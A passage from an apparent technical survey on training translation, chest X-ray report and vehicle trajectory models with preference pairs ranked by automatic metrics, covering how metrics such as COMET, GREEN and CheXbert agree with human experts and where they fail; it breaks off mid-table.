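Learned metrics can miss obvious faults that their training ratings don't include. Juraska and colleagues altered translations and counted how often MetricX-24 scored the original above the altered version. When the final stage of training used only MQM ratings, the original scored higher in 51% of cases where the altered version was an empty string, about as often as guessing, and in 69% of cases where part of the text was missing. After the team added direct assessments and a small number of artificial bad translations to the training data, the figures were 97% and 96%.

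### Metrics tested against professional linguists

In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) checked their metric against human ratings before using it to make training data. They drew 200 source texts each from the English-German and Chinese-English test sets of WMT23 and translated them with five systems: Google Translate, GPT-4 and three open models. One professional linguist per language pair rated all five translations of each text from 0 to 100. Each linguist spent 10 to 11 hours and produced 1,000 ratings.

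The team then compared the linguists' rankings with each metric's. Kendall's tau, the first figure in each pair of columns, is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Without ties, a tau of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the same order. The second figure is the share of texts for which the metric's top choice was also the linguist's, or tied for it.

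| Metric | English-German, tau | English-German, best found | Chinese-English, tau | Chinese-English, best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.229 | 47.0% | 0.289 | 42.9% |
| MetricX-23-XL | 0.206 | 39.4% | 0.342 | 45.5% |
| Average of two xCOMET models | 0.270 | 47.0% | 0.336 | 48.7% |
| COMET, with a reference | 0.234 | 50.5% | 0.169 | 47.1% |

Agrawal and colleagues chose the average of the two xCOMET models. They describe it as the best overall at finding the top translation, although COMET with a reference did better on English-German.

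The 47.0% and 48.7% can be compared with two simple baselines. The linguists often gave several translations the same top score, so a random choice would have been right for about 26% of the English-German texts and 39% of the Chinese-English ones. The Chinese-English linguist ranked Google Translate first or joint first for 114 of the 200 texts, so always choosing it would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the metrics.

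The team used the xCOMET average to build a dataset called MT-Pref. Six systems translated about 1,000 new texts in each of 18 language directions, and the highest- and lowest-scoring translations of each text became a preference pair. The linguists did not rate any of these 18,000 pairs.

The team then trained TowerInstruct-7B, an open translation model, with several methods, including contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model and adds a term that keeps the chosen translation probable. The table shows averages for translation out of English on WMT23. chrF measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with the reference. The last column shows how often a model gave the translation the linguists judged best a higher probability than the one they judged worst.

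| Model | chrF | COMET | MetricX (lower is better) | Agreement with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct-7B | 52.25 | 84.32 | 1.78 | 53.25% |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 53.29 | 84.26 | 1.92 | 58.50% |
| DPO | 49.90 | 84.64 | 1.44 | 59.50% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 52.42 | 84.99 | 1.58 | 58.25% |
| CPO | 52.95 | 85.05 | 1.59 | 59.50% |
| TowerInstruct-13B, no extra training | 54.15 | 85.17 | 1.57 | 59.50% |

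CPO brought the smaller model close to the larger one on the two learned metrics. Plain SFT on only the chosen translations also produced most of the gain in agreement with the linguists. DPO alone lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected translations, which may explain the drop in chrF. Its loss can still decrease when this happens, as long as the probability of the rejected translations falls more.

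Agrawal and colleagues point out that nobody rated the trained models' translations. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) did collect human ratings for a similar method in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences, and a large version of CometKiwi scored them. Training then raised the correlation between those scores and the probabilities a Tower model gave to the same translations. On 200 English-Chinese outputs, native Chinese speakers preferred the trained model's translation 106 times and the original model's 32 times, with 62 ties. The average rating rose from 4.77 to 5.49 out of 6.

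This gain does not seem to come from imitating GPT-4o-mini. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model with SFT on only the highest-scoring translations, its scores on three learned metrics changed by at most 0.3 points, whereas the full method raised them by 1.2 to 3.5 points. The full method worked less well when they replaced CometKiwi with COMET, which needs a reference translation. Even the COMET score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 when they trained with CometKiwi. They think a reference-based metric favours translations worded like the reference, so the model learns from a narrower range of good translations.

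### How a weak metric can make useful pairs

A metric that ranks the linguists' favourite translation first less than half the time can still order most training pairs correctly. Suppose a metric's score is a translation's true quality, on a scale of 0 to 100, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. It then orders two translations correctly with probability Φ(g / (10√2)), where g is the gap in true quality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

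| Gap in true quality | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 56% |
| 10 points | 76% |
| 20 points | 92% |

The linguists were mostly comparing translations of similar quality. On English-German, the five systems' average ratings ranged from 83 to 88, and the differences were not statistically significant. The pool for MT-Pref was more varied and included NLLB, a 2022 translation model that supplied about 46% of the rejected translations. Choosing the best and worst of up to six translations further widens the quality gap between them.

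The metric was therefore probably right more often on the MT-Pref pairs than on the linguists' texts, though no one has measured this. The table makes the metric look somewhat better than it is, because a translation can score highest in its group through a large error in its favour, and real errors are not random.

Pairs with a wide gap also have a drawback. If one system supplies most of the rejected translations, a model can lower its training loss by avoiding features typical of that system's output, without learning to tell good translations from very good ones. Agrawal and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained on an older dataset in which GPT-4 had written 45% of the chosen translations. The chosen translations were longer on average than the rejected ones. After training, the model's output was also longer, and its chrF score for translation out of English fell from 52.25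 to 49.87 even though its COMET score rose.

### Metric interference

COMET, CometKiwi and xCOMET come from overlapping teams and are trained on much the same ratings, so when a translation system is trained using one of them, a higher score on another is weak evidence that its translations have improved. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference, which arises when developers build and evaluate a system with the same metric or related ones.

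They studied it mainly in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a way of choosing a translation while the software is running:

1. The model writes several translations of the source text, in this case 20.
2. A metric compares each translation with the others, treating those as references.
3. The program outputs the translation with the highest average score.

This makes metrics that need a reference usable on new text. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Tower model translating from English into Chinese. Greedy decoding, the baseline, picks the most probable next token at every step and uses no metric.

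| Decoding | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised their COMET score by 1.16 points. If two systems that had not used the metric differed by that much, people would prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores also improved, but chrF fell by 3.48 points. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since chrF also penalizes good translations that are worded differently from the reference.

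The distortion is clearer in individual sentences. When a sentence's chrF score did not change, its COMET score still rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing translations by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but by less.

The same thing happened when Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human scores from WMT24. For a given difference in human score, COMET gave a large Tower system that used COMET decoding a bigger lead over its competitors than it gave GPT-4. That Tower system came first in all 11 language pairs in the competition's automatic ranking, but not in the human one.

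Using a metric to select training data caused milder interference. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, selected either at random or by one of three metrics. On each of the three metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest. Still, selected data produced better scores than random data on most metrics, including chrF and BLEU. The team did not test preference training, so nobody knows how much interference inflates results like those for MT-Pref. The MetricX improvement in the MT-Pref results is somewhat reassuring because Google built MetricX separately, but MetricX scores also improved under COMET decoding.

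Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction called MintAdjust, which trains a program to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations chosen without any metric. The predicted score then replaces the affected system's COMET score. The researchers measured how closely the resulting comparisons between systems matched those from human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

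| Score used | All pairs of systems | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made almost no difference overall but helped slightly with strong systems. Switching to another metric, the usual advice, gave lower agreement than keeping the affected one. A version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics and learned from other teams' translations reached 0.8656 on all pairs, but the researchers found that combination by trying many on the same test data.

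### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25 and WMT26

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested three reference-free metrics on 25,824 human-rated translations from WMT25, produced by 37 systems in seven language pairs. The last column covers only the 1,409 translations that people rated best for each source paragraph.

| Metric | Pairs of translations in the same order as people | Kendall's tau for the ranking of systems | Correlation with ratings among the best translations |
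|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 58.3% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 56.6% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| xCOMET-XL | 55.9% | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Agreement of 56% to 58% is not much better than guessing, even though the pool included both weak and strong systems. The metrics also ranked whole systems poorly, although averaging over many translations usually cancels random errors. A tau of 0.29 means that about 65% of system pairs were in the right order, and a tau of 0.12 means that only 56% were. These metrics must therefore consistently favour some systems.

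For WMT26, Kanojia and colleagues used the metrics to build substitute references for texts that had no human translation. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with different prompts, and a selection program based mainly on MetricX chose one translation of each document. Ranking 38 competing systems by chrF against these references gave a tau of 0.63 with the human ranking. On texts that also had a translation written from scratch by a person, tau was 0.83 with the substitute references and 0.82 with the human ones, across the 30 systems that could be compared.

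A simple overlap score with a good reference can thus rank systems well. The figures for the two years are not directly comparable, since the systems and languages differ. In 2026, chrF was also clearly biased towards GPT-5.5, which came first on chrF but eighth with human raters. GPT-5.5 had produced 23% of the substitute references, so chrF partly measured how closely the model's translations resembled its own earlier output.

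Selection by metric also kept the wrong translations of many documents. Human raters scored the substitute references along with the competing systems. The references translated by GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within 2 points out of 100 of the strongest systems, but those from open models specialized in translation scored 14 to 17 points below those systems. This may be because some developers tune such models on the same family of metrics.

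### Errors that learned metrics reward

The first version of the selection program chose 154 documents that a language-identification tool marked as in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms involving Indonesian. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh, and combining several metrics did not help because they all shared this fault. A penalty based on the language-identification tool removed every such case and barely changed the average MetricX score.

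Slang causes errors that are harder to catch. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts, with each translation rated by people from 0 to 3. One post asks a seller how much something cost, using a slang word for money that literally means "metre". xCOMET gave a score of 0.88 to a translation that asked how many metres the person bought.

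In 29% of all the samples, xCOMET gave more than 0.7 to a translation that people had rated 0 or 1. The dataset contains equal numbers of each rating, so this was the case for nearly 60% of the poor translations. Average scores even moved in the wrong direction:

| Severity of errors, according to people | Human rating (0 to 3) | xCOMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
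| Minor | 1.82 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Severe | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Qiu and colleagues argue that the metrics reward closeness to the source text, so they give high scores to literal translations of slang, even though a good translation has to depart from the source. This can explain only part of the result, since cultural errors accounted for only 47% of the poor translations that xCOMET scored highly. The dataset also contains far more slang and far more bad translations than ordinary text does, so 29% is not an error rate to expect elsewhere.

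Fluent mistranslations matter for safety because many users can't detect them. Agrawal and colleagues warn that people who don't know one of the two languages may trust a fluent translation without checking it. Training on a metric that rewards these mistakes makes them more common, and evaluation with a related metric would show an improvement.

More specialized ratings can reduce the problem. Qiu and colleagues trained a judge model with 8 billion parameters on 13,128 rated translations of social media posts, then used its scores as the reward for a translation model. Two independent judge models, but no people, evaluated the outputs. The share of poor translations fell from 25.6% to 4.9% according to the first judge and from 30.6% to 7.4% according to the second. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 9.7% and 16.0%, respectively.

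### Disagreement between human raters

Part of the gap between metrics and human preferences comes from disagreement among annotators. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) cites earlier findings that annotators agree with each other at a Kendall's tau of only about 0.2 to 0.45, even on WMT's careful MQM ratings. Ignoring ties, this means that two annotators rank 60% to 73% of pairs in the same order. The xCOMET average in the MT-Pref study, at 0.27 and 0.34, falls within the same tau range. Agrawal and colleagues had only one linguist per language pair in that study, so their data can't show how often a second linguist would have preferred a different translation.

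Disagreement among human raters limits how well a metric can match any one of them, but a metric trained on many raters' judgments could match their average better than a single rater does. This disagreement doesn't explain the errors described in the previous section, because raters may reasonably differ over which of two good Kazakh translations is better, but they should agree on whether a text is in Kazakh.

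Tan and Monz tried to reduce the effect of inconsistent ratings by training on comparisons instead of scores. One rater may give two translations 70 and 80 while another gives them 85 and 95, but both agree on which is better. Their metric, ReMedy, learns with the Bradley-Terry formula, like a reward model, and also uses the size of the difference in ratings. Starting from the same 0.5-billion-parameter language model as COMET, it raised accuracy on individual translations in WMT22 from 54.5% to 55.4%. A version with 9 billion parameters reached 60.2% on WMT24, against 58.5% for MetricX-24 and 57.6% for xCOMET. These percentages also count correctly predicted ties, so they aren't directly comparable with the 56% to 58% from WMT25.

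The metric that agreed better with human judgments also produced a better translation model, at least on automatic scores. When Tan and Monz used ReMedy instead of xCOMET to choose the preference pairs for a 13-billion-parameter model, BLEU on WMT23 rose from 28.0 to 29.4, and even the xCOMET score rose slightly, from 88.1 to 88.2.

### Small metrics and large judge models

General language models don't necessarily judge translations better than a small specialized metric. Gehrmann tested the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, on the hard half of a benchmark for reward models. The task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher, and in this half the ratings were close. The other two rows show the best general models on the same test.

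| Model | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 68% | 86% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 80% | 71% | 77% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 69% | 79% | 62% | 76% |

CometKiwi clearly won on translation into Chinese and came within a point of the best model on translation into German. It lost by 12 and 18 points on translation into English, the language general models handle best. Gehrmann also found that a specialized metric beat prompted language models at checking whether an article supports its summary. The metric, a model trained on human ratings, had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, while no prompted model exceeded 0.50.

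Newer judge models do better than metrics in some areas but are far from reliable. On the social media posts in Qiu and colleagues' study, agreement with human ratings (Cohen's kappa) was 0.44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.34 for GPT-5.5 and 0.16 for Qwen3-235B, compared with 0.07 for CometKiwi and 0.01 for xCOMET. The specialized 8-billion-parameter judge reached 0.37.

Gehrmann argues that researchers on metrics and on reward models are solving much the same problem without learning from each other. Fewer than 10% of the citations he counted went from one field to the other. He also argues that reward models differ from metrics because they have to reflect a developer's policies, including which requests to refuse. A translation metric scores only how well the translation conveys the source, so an accurate translation of a bomb threat can receive full marks.

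## Chest X-ray reports ranked against a radiologist's report

Judging which of two draft reports is better requires studying the X-ray, and few radiologists are available to do it. Two research teams that tested metrics against radiologists' preferences collected only about 100 pairs each. But radiologists write reports as part of their normal work, so finished reports are plentiful. The public dataset MIMIC-CXR contains reports on 227,835 chest X-ray examinations.

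In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used these reports to build preference pairs without asking any radiologist to choose between reports. A model wrote several drafts for each old X-ray, and a metric compared each draft with the report the radiologist wrote at the time. The team compared texts because it is hard to obtain a good judge model that checks a report against the image.

Reports can be ranked this way only for past patients. A new patient has no reference report until a radiologist has read the X-ray and written one, which makes a generated draft unnecessary.

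The reference is also one radiologist's reading. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset in which 2 to 36 radiologists interpreted each image, cautions that the original report may not always be the definitive truth. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule, the metric penalizes a model that reports it.

### How GREEN counts errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with about 7 billion parameters to compare a generated report with a reference. It learned from 100,000 pairs of reports annotated by GPT-4, not from human ratings. The model lists the findings on which the two reports agree and counts six kinds of error:

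- a finding that is not in the reference
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the reference doesn't make
- a missing comparison with an earlier X-ray

It also decides whether each error is clinically significant, meaning that it could change a decision about the patient. The score is:

GREEN = m / (m + e)

Here m is the number of matched findings and e the number of significant errors. If nothing matches, the score is 0. A report with three matched findings and one significant error gets 3/4, or 0.75. All significant errors count equally, so missing a life-threatening pneumothorax (air that can collapse a lung) lowers the score as much as missing a nodule that needs a follow-up scan.

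The formula can also reward repetition. If the report repeats its three correct findings and the model counts them again, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86, although the report contains no new information.

Ostmeier and colleagues first tested GREEN on ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 reports. Kendall's tau between GREEN and the radiologists' total error counts was 0.63, compared with 0.49 for BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, and 0.35 for BLEU. Tau was 0.79 for GREEN's error count without the formula, and 0.81 between the radiologists themselves.

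The second test is closer to what DPO needs. For each of 100 X-rays, two radiologists picked the better of two reports from the same small model. The team dropped the pairs on which the radiologists disagreed. GREEN matched their choice in 62% of the remaining pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 75%, which just includes the 50% expected from guessing. The same formula applied to GPT-4's error counts matched their choice in 68%.

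### CheXbert scores

CheXbert is a program that reads a report and marks which of 14 categories are present. Twelve are findings such as pneumonia or a fracture, one covers devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and one means that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal. For each category, the CheXbert score compares the marks for the generated reports with those for the references:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

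TP is the number of X-rays for which both reports mention the finding, FP the number for which only the generated report does, and FN the number for which only the reference does. Suppose the references mention 30 cases of pneumonia and the generated reports mention 20, of which 10 are correct. F1 is then 20 / (20 + 10 + 20), or 0.4.

A macro average gives every category equal weight, while a micro average pools the counts, so common findings count for more. Hein and colleagues averaged four scores: the macro and micro scores for all 14 categories and for a subset of five. None of these scores reflects which side a finding is on or how severe it is.

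### Building the pairs and training the models

Hein and colleagues started with CheXagent (8 billion parameters) and the newer and stronger CheXagent-2 (3 billion), both already trained to write reports by supervised fine-tuning. They used 80,000 MIMIC-CXR examples for the first and 148,000 for the second. Each model wrote four reports per example, and the team used GREEN or BERTScore to build pairs in the usual way. They dropped examples where all four reports tied, which removed 1.6% of CheXagent's examples with GREEN and 0.04% with BERTScore.

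They trained CheXagent with DPO and four related methods:

- LC-DPO adds a term for the difference in length between the two reports.
- IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected reports instead of pushing them ever further apart.
- KTO learns from single reports marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.
- ORPO combines imitation of the chosen report with a penalty on the rejected one, and needs no frozen copy of the model.

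For CheXagent-2 they had only enough computing power to test DPO.

### Longer reports and a length-controlled score

The team trained each method with several settings and picked the best by its GREEN score on validation data. For CheXagent, this favoured settings that produced very long reports, whereas the references averaged 58.4 words.

| Training method, pairs ranked by GREEN | Words per report, settings picked by GREEN | Words per report, settings picked by length-controlled GREEN |
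|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| LC-DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

Most of the extra text repeated findings, either word for word or in other words. To counter this, Hein and colleagues introduced a length-controlled score:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(L, 1)

L is the length of the generated report divided by the length of the reference. A report that scores 0.6 but is twice as long as the reference drops to 0.3, while a report shorter than the reference keeps its score. Using LC-GREEN to pick the settings cut the average DPO report from 140.2 words to 68.7. Because computing power was limited, the team didn't rebuild the preference pairs with LC-GREEN, so the pairs still contained any bias from GREEN.

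CheXagent's chosen reports were only 6.9% longer than its rejected ones, yet DPO could make its output two and a half times as long. CheXagent-2's chosen reports were 19.3% longer, but its output grew by only 30%, to 60.9 words, which is close to the length of the references. A developer who checked only the average lengths in the training pairs would have expected CheXagent-2's output to grow more than CheXagent's.

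Other metrics instead favor reports that are too short. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards for one X-ray model. Training with RadGraph F1, which compares the findings and body parts extracted from both reports, led to very short reports and improved only that metric. Training with BERTScore or the word-overlap score GLEU improved all the metrics.

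### When BERTScore did better than GREEN

The next table shows results on about 2,300 test examinations. The CheXbert scores matter most here because neither set of pairs came from CheXbert.

| Model and training | GREEN | LC-GREEN | Average CheXbert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 0.249 | 0.218 | 47.9 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by GREEN | 0.325 | 0.263 | 51.4 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by BERTScore | 0.285 | 0.242 | 53.7 |
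| KTO, pairs ranked by GREEN | 0.328 | 0.293 | 51.7 |
| KTO, pairs ranked by BERTScore | 0.304 | 0.279 | 54.6 |
| CheXagent-2 | 0.326 | 0.297 | 55.1 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by GREEN | 0.387 | 0.339 | 56.4 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by BERTScore | 0.352 | 0.326 | 55.0 |

Preference training clearly helped CheXagent and barely changed its average accuracy on six other X-ray tasks. Surprisingly, ranking reports with BERTScore, a general-purpose metric that takes little compute, led to better CheXbert scores than ranking them with GREEN, which Ostmeier's team had designed for radiology. Hein and colleagues suggest this may be because over-optimization was more of a problem with GREEN.

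Another possible reason is that training on GREEN improved the model in ways that don't affect CheXbert scores, since GREEN also counts errors of location and severity. GREEN and BERTScore also seem to have selected similarly good reports. The reports chosen with GREEN had a micro CheXbert score of 0.668 and the rejected ones 0.506, compared with 0.680 and 0.488 for BERTScore.

BERTScore did not have this advantage on CheXagent-2, where its pairs left the average CheXbert score unchanged and GREEN's raised it by 1.3 points. Most of these differences are too small to be reliable. The only statistically significant increase was in the micro score over all 14 categories, which rose from 57.8 to 59.7 with both metrics.

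The scores for individual findings are more worrying than the averages:

| Finding | CheXagent-2 | DPO with GREEN | DPO with BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.720 | 0.738 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.672 | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.527 | 0.526 | 0.550 |
| Fracture | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.271 |
| Lung lesion | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.166 |
| Pneumonia | 0.284 | 0.325 | 0.066 |

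With BERTScore pairs, the F1 score for pneumonia fell by more than three quarters while the micro average rose. It is unclear from F1 whether the model missed more cases or reported more false ones. Scores for uncommon findings are noisy, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss as noise. A hospital that chose the model by its micro average could get one that is much worse than before at reporting pneumonia, a serious disease that needs treatment.

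### Clinical errors that the metrics miss

GREEN agrees with radiologists much less on reports by current models than on ReXVal. For *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists marked the errors in 624 reports by three models, one of them a CheXagent model. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) introduced RadJudge, a set of 30 deliberately difficult cases. A metric passes a case if it ranks several reports in the order three radiologists agreed on. In the first two columns below, a positive number means reports with higher scores had fewer errors.

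| Metric | ReXVal, tau with all errors | *RadEval*, tau with significant errors | RadJudge cases passed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 4 |
| ROUGE | 0.56 | 0.04 | 2 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 6 |
| CheXbert | not given | −0.07 | 8 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 10 |

The ReXVal reports were real reports on other patients, and many were therefore badly wrong and easy to rank. On the *RadEval* reports, GREEN's correlation was still positive, but a tau of 0.18 means it put only about 59% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. CheXbert's correlation was slightly negative.

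DPO compares reports on the same X-ray, and in such comparisons the gap between GREEN and BERTScore, the two metrics Hein's team used, almost disappears. When Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same examination, tau was 0.20 for GREEN and 0.16 for BERTScore. This may partly explain why pairs ranked by BERTScore worked so well.

The metrics' agreement with the radiologists also depends heavily on the kind of error. For missing findings, CheXbert's tau was 0.50 and GREEN's was 0.25. For false findings, wrong locations and wrong severities, none of the nine metrics showed a clear relationship with the radiologists' counts. The CheXbert gains in *CheXalign* are therefore decent evidence that the models' reports omitted fewer findings, but poor evidence that they contained fewer false ones.

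The results on RadJudge are similar. GREEN passed all three cases about location, but none of those about false findings, the patient's age and history, or the relative seriousness of errors. Calcium in the aorta, for example, is normal at 75 but unusual at 25, and GREEN doesn't receive the patient's age. CheXbert failed every case about location or measurements. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives the example of a tumour reported as 4 cm instead of 8 cm, an error that could change the treatment.

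Baharoon and colleagues proposed a metric, also called CRIMSON, that ignores normal findings and weights each abnormal one by urgency: 1 if urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but not urgently, 0.25 if it needs no action, and 0 if expected at the patient's age. It passed all 30 cases, though the same team wrote both the metric and the test.

Writing style affects scores too. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, had a language model rewrite reference reports in other common styles. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of the rewritten reports would lead to the same clinical decisions. Yet shortening the passages on normal findings changed which of nine models ranked first on one widely used metric. Training on such a metric would partly teach a model the reporting style of the hospital that supplied the references.

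One of those habits is comparing an X-ray with the patient's previous one. In *CheXalign*, the trained models often described a finding as "stable" even when they were given no earlier image. A metric that compares only texts can reward this whenever the radiologist also wrote "stable".

Newer judge models do considerably better. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Gemma 4 31B to match the findings in two reports and grade each difference. On the *RadEval* reports, its count of significant errors reached a tau of 0.52. Asking the same model directly for the number of significant errors gave 0.56, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the stronger model. Repeating correct findings can raise a report's GREEN score, but it doesn't lower either of these error counts.

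Disagreement among radiologists will remain a problem even with better metrics. On body CT reports, the tau between radiologists' error counts was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant errors.

### Few checks by radiologists after training

In *CheXalign*, one radiologist reviewed 18 reports on three X-rays that the researchers had picked as interesting. In one case, CheXagent-2 had missed fluid around both lungs and wrongly called the rest of the lungs clear, and training with either GREEN or BERTScore corrected both errors. The radiologist found more mistakes in reports from BERTScore-trained models than in those from GREEN-trained ones, although CheXagent's CheXbert results were better with BERTScore training. Three hand-picked cases can't settle which ranking is right, and Hein and colleagues write that the study needs a thorough evaluation by radiologists to be complete.

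Later studies have not filled this gap. Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied the same combination of GREEN and DPO to CT scans in *μ² Tokenizer*. On one dataset the GREEN score rose from 0.281 to 0.346, but they evaluated the reports only with automatic metrics, including GREEN.

In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) asked doctors. They used the sum of CheXbert accuracy, RadGraph F1 and ROUGE as the reward. Training a single model on this reward raised RadGraph F1 from 0.209 to 0.299, but lowered CheXbert F1 from 0.523 to 0.502 and GREEN from 0.388 to 0.377. A system of four models, three for different regions of the chest and one to combine their findings, improved on all of these measures.

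Six physicians then compared that system's reports on 10 X-rays with the original radiologists' reports, without knowing which was which. Their votes were almost even, slightly favoring the system. This is encouraging, but 10 X-rays are too few to reveal rare and dangerous errors. The physicians also didn't see reports from the untrained model, so we can't tell from their votes whether training on the metrics helped.

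*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) trained a model with rewards based on a list of abnormalities and tested it with expert readers. The model made the readers more confident and helped them finish reports faster, especially on abnormal X-rays. However, confidence is a risky measure of success because a fluent report with a serious omission could also raise it.

Corbière and colleagues suggest comparing models with a fixed template that calls every X-ray normal, since a radiologist could start from that instead of a model's draft. On MIMIC-CXR, the template had 2.53 significant errors per report by their metric. CheXagent-2, without the extra training from *CheXalign*, had the fewest of ten models, with 2.08. On CT scans, models were significantly worse than the template in 38 of 41 tests, mostly because they added more false findings than correct ones. Even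 a model that beats the template may not save a radiologist any time, and the researchers say a study with real readers is still needed to measure that.

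## Predicted traffic ranked by collisions and distance from the recorded future

A self-driving car has to predict where other road users will go before it can plan its path. It usually has one program that detects vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, another that predicts their movements over the next few seconds, and a third that plans a path around them. The predictor works from a map and the recent positions of these road users. It has no direct information about what other drivers intend, so it outputs several possible futures for the scene, typically six, and gives each a probability.

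*Improving Consistency in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Preference Optimization* (Azevedo, Achaji and colleagues, 2025) trained predictors on predicted futures ranked by a formula instead of by people. The formula combines each future's distance from what actually happened with a penalty for collisions between the predicted vehicles.

### Accurate futures and consistent futures

A joint future contains one path for every road user in the scene. A forecast is accurate if one of its futures is close to what happened, and a future is consistent if its vehicles don't run into each other. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, give the example of a car merging into a busy road. The car may push in and make the others slow down, or it may wait while they keep their speed. A future in which the car pushes in and the others keep their speed ends in a crash, although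 each path is reasonable by itself.

Marginal predictors often make this mistake because they predict each road user's path separately. Joint predictors model how road users affect one another. Azevedo and colleagues note that marginal predictors are simpler to train and usually more accurate for individual vehicles.

Researchers measure accuracy by displacement error. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and recorded positions over all time steps, while the final displacement error (FDE) uses only the endpoints. With several futures, the best one counts, and there are two ways to choose it:

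minFDE = (1/N) Σₙ minₖ ‖pₖₙ − p\*ₙ‖

MinJointFDE = minₖ (1/N) Σₙ ‖pₖₙ − p\*ₙ‖

N is the number of road users, pₖₙ is the predicted endpoint of road user n in future k, and p\*ₙ is the recorded endpoint. The first formula, minFDE, uses the best path for each road user, even if those paths come from different futures. The second, MinJointFDE, uses the best complete future. Suppose a forecast has two futures for two cars. In one, the errors are 0.5 metres for the first car and 5 metres for the second, and in the other the errors are reversed. minFDE is 0.5 metres, but MinJointFDE is 2.75 metres because neither future is accurate for both cars.

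Weng and colleagues tested pedestrian predictors with 20 futures each and found that the joint error was often twice the marginal error. They then added the joint error to the training objectives of two predictors. One of them, AgentFormer, had an average collision rate 16% below the previous best, although its objective had no collision term.

### A cost for ranking futures

Azevedo and colleagues give each future k a cost, and the future with the lowest cost ranks first:

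Cₖ = avgFDEₖ + λRₖ

avgFDEₖ is the final displacement error averaged over all road users in that future. Rₖ is the collision penalty. For every pair of road users and every time step, the program calculates a closeness of 1 − d/r, where d is the distance between them and r is a threshold. It ignores pairs further apart than r and averages the remaining values. Rₖ is therefore 0 if nobody comes within r of anyone else, and close to 1 if two vehicles occupy the same spot. The team set the weight λ to 1,000 so that futures with collisions would fall to the bottom.

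The next table ranks three invented futures, with r set to 1 metre.

| Future | Average final error | Closest approach | R | Cost without collision term | Cost with collision term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 0.6 m, at one time step | 0.4 | 1.0 | 401.0 |
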